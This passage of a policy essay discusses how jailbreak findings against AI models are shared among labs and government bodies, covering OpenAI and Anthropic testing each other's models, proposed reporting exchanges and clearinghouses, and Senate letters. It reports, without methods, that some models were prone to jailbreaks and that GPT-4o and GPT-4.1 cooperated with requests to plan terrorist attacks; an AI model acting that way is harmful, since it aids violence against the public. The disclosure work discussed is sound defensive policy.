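An institute could use the exchange without joining it. After reporting a jailbreak to OpenAI, AISI could ask the company to pass it on to the other members. OpenAI would control what it revealed about its own safeguards, and AISI wouldn't have to break a confidence. AISI could then check in its next round of tests whether the other companies had fixed the flaw. If OpenAI refused or delayed, AISI could still send a general notice of its own.

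Companies can also test each other's models directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI tested two Claude models and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. OpenAI found that Claude was more prone to certain jailbreaks than its own models, and Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests to plan terrorist attacks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Both companies published their results. So the leading labs will sometimes let a competitor learn about their weaknesses, at least when each side learns something in return.

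A proposed exchange for incident reports would include many more companies. In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, published draft plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would notify any affected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The exchange could suit reports of unwanted behaviour by AI agents, which companies often can't fix with a patch.

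### The proposals of 2026

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would make someone responsible for checking whether a jailbreak affects several companies. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on models across the industry and judge how dangerous it was. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

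CNAS recommended sharing the information across government and publishing it when safe, but it did not explicitly recommend warning other developers. CNAS may have assumed officials would do this, since it would be odd for them to discover that an attack worked on Google's model and not tell Google. The recommendation is still worth stating because the NSA is involved, and an intelligence agency is more likely than CAISI to want to keep a flaw for its own use.

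Writing in AI Frontiers in August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected labs and relevant government bodies about a flaw at the same time. Labs would get a limited period to fix the flaw before the researcher who found it could publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want companies to change their confidentiality agreements so that researchers can report a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects.

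They based the clearinghouse on the CERT Coordination Center, which has helped companies coordinate fixes for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave designed their clearinghouse for outside researchers who attack released models. An institute could submit its own findings, but for an unreleased model it would still need the developer's permission to share anything confidential. Gleave has a professional interest in the subject because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

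Congress has shown more interest in testing than in what happens to the findings. On 13 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, head of the Super Intelligence Force, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked for stronger safety standards, more money and expertise for CAISI, and testing by national laboratories and qualified outsiders. Neither that announcement nor Johnson's report on the letter mentions telling one lab about a flaw in another's model. More testers would find more flaws, but the findings could become even more scattered if each tester signed its own confidentiality agreement.

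No public reply to the letter has turned up. Clayton said on 17 October that a central priority of the Force was deciding how AI companies should report incidents, and that it was considering making reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force has also described reporting as a national security duty but has not explained how the government would enforce it, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Officials would learn about more flaws from mandatory reports, but other labs would benefit only if the officials passed the information on.

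The senators wrote to Clayton again on 17 November, this time asking for a national effort to find and fix software vulnerabilities with AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They proposed that AI developers, security companies and federal agencies work together, and wanted defensive tools to reach hospitals and small businesses as well as large technology companies. They did not ask CAISI to share its test findings with other developers. The Force's recommendations are due by 1 February 2027, so it still has time to propose a rule on sharing them.
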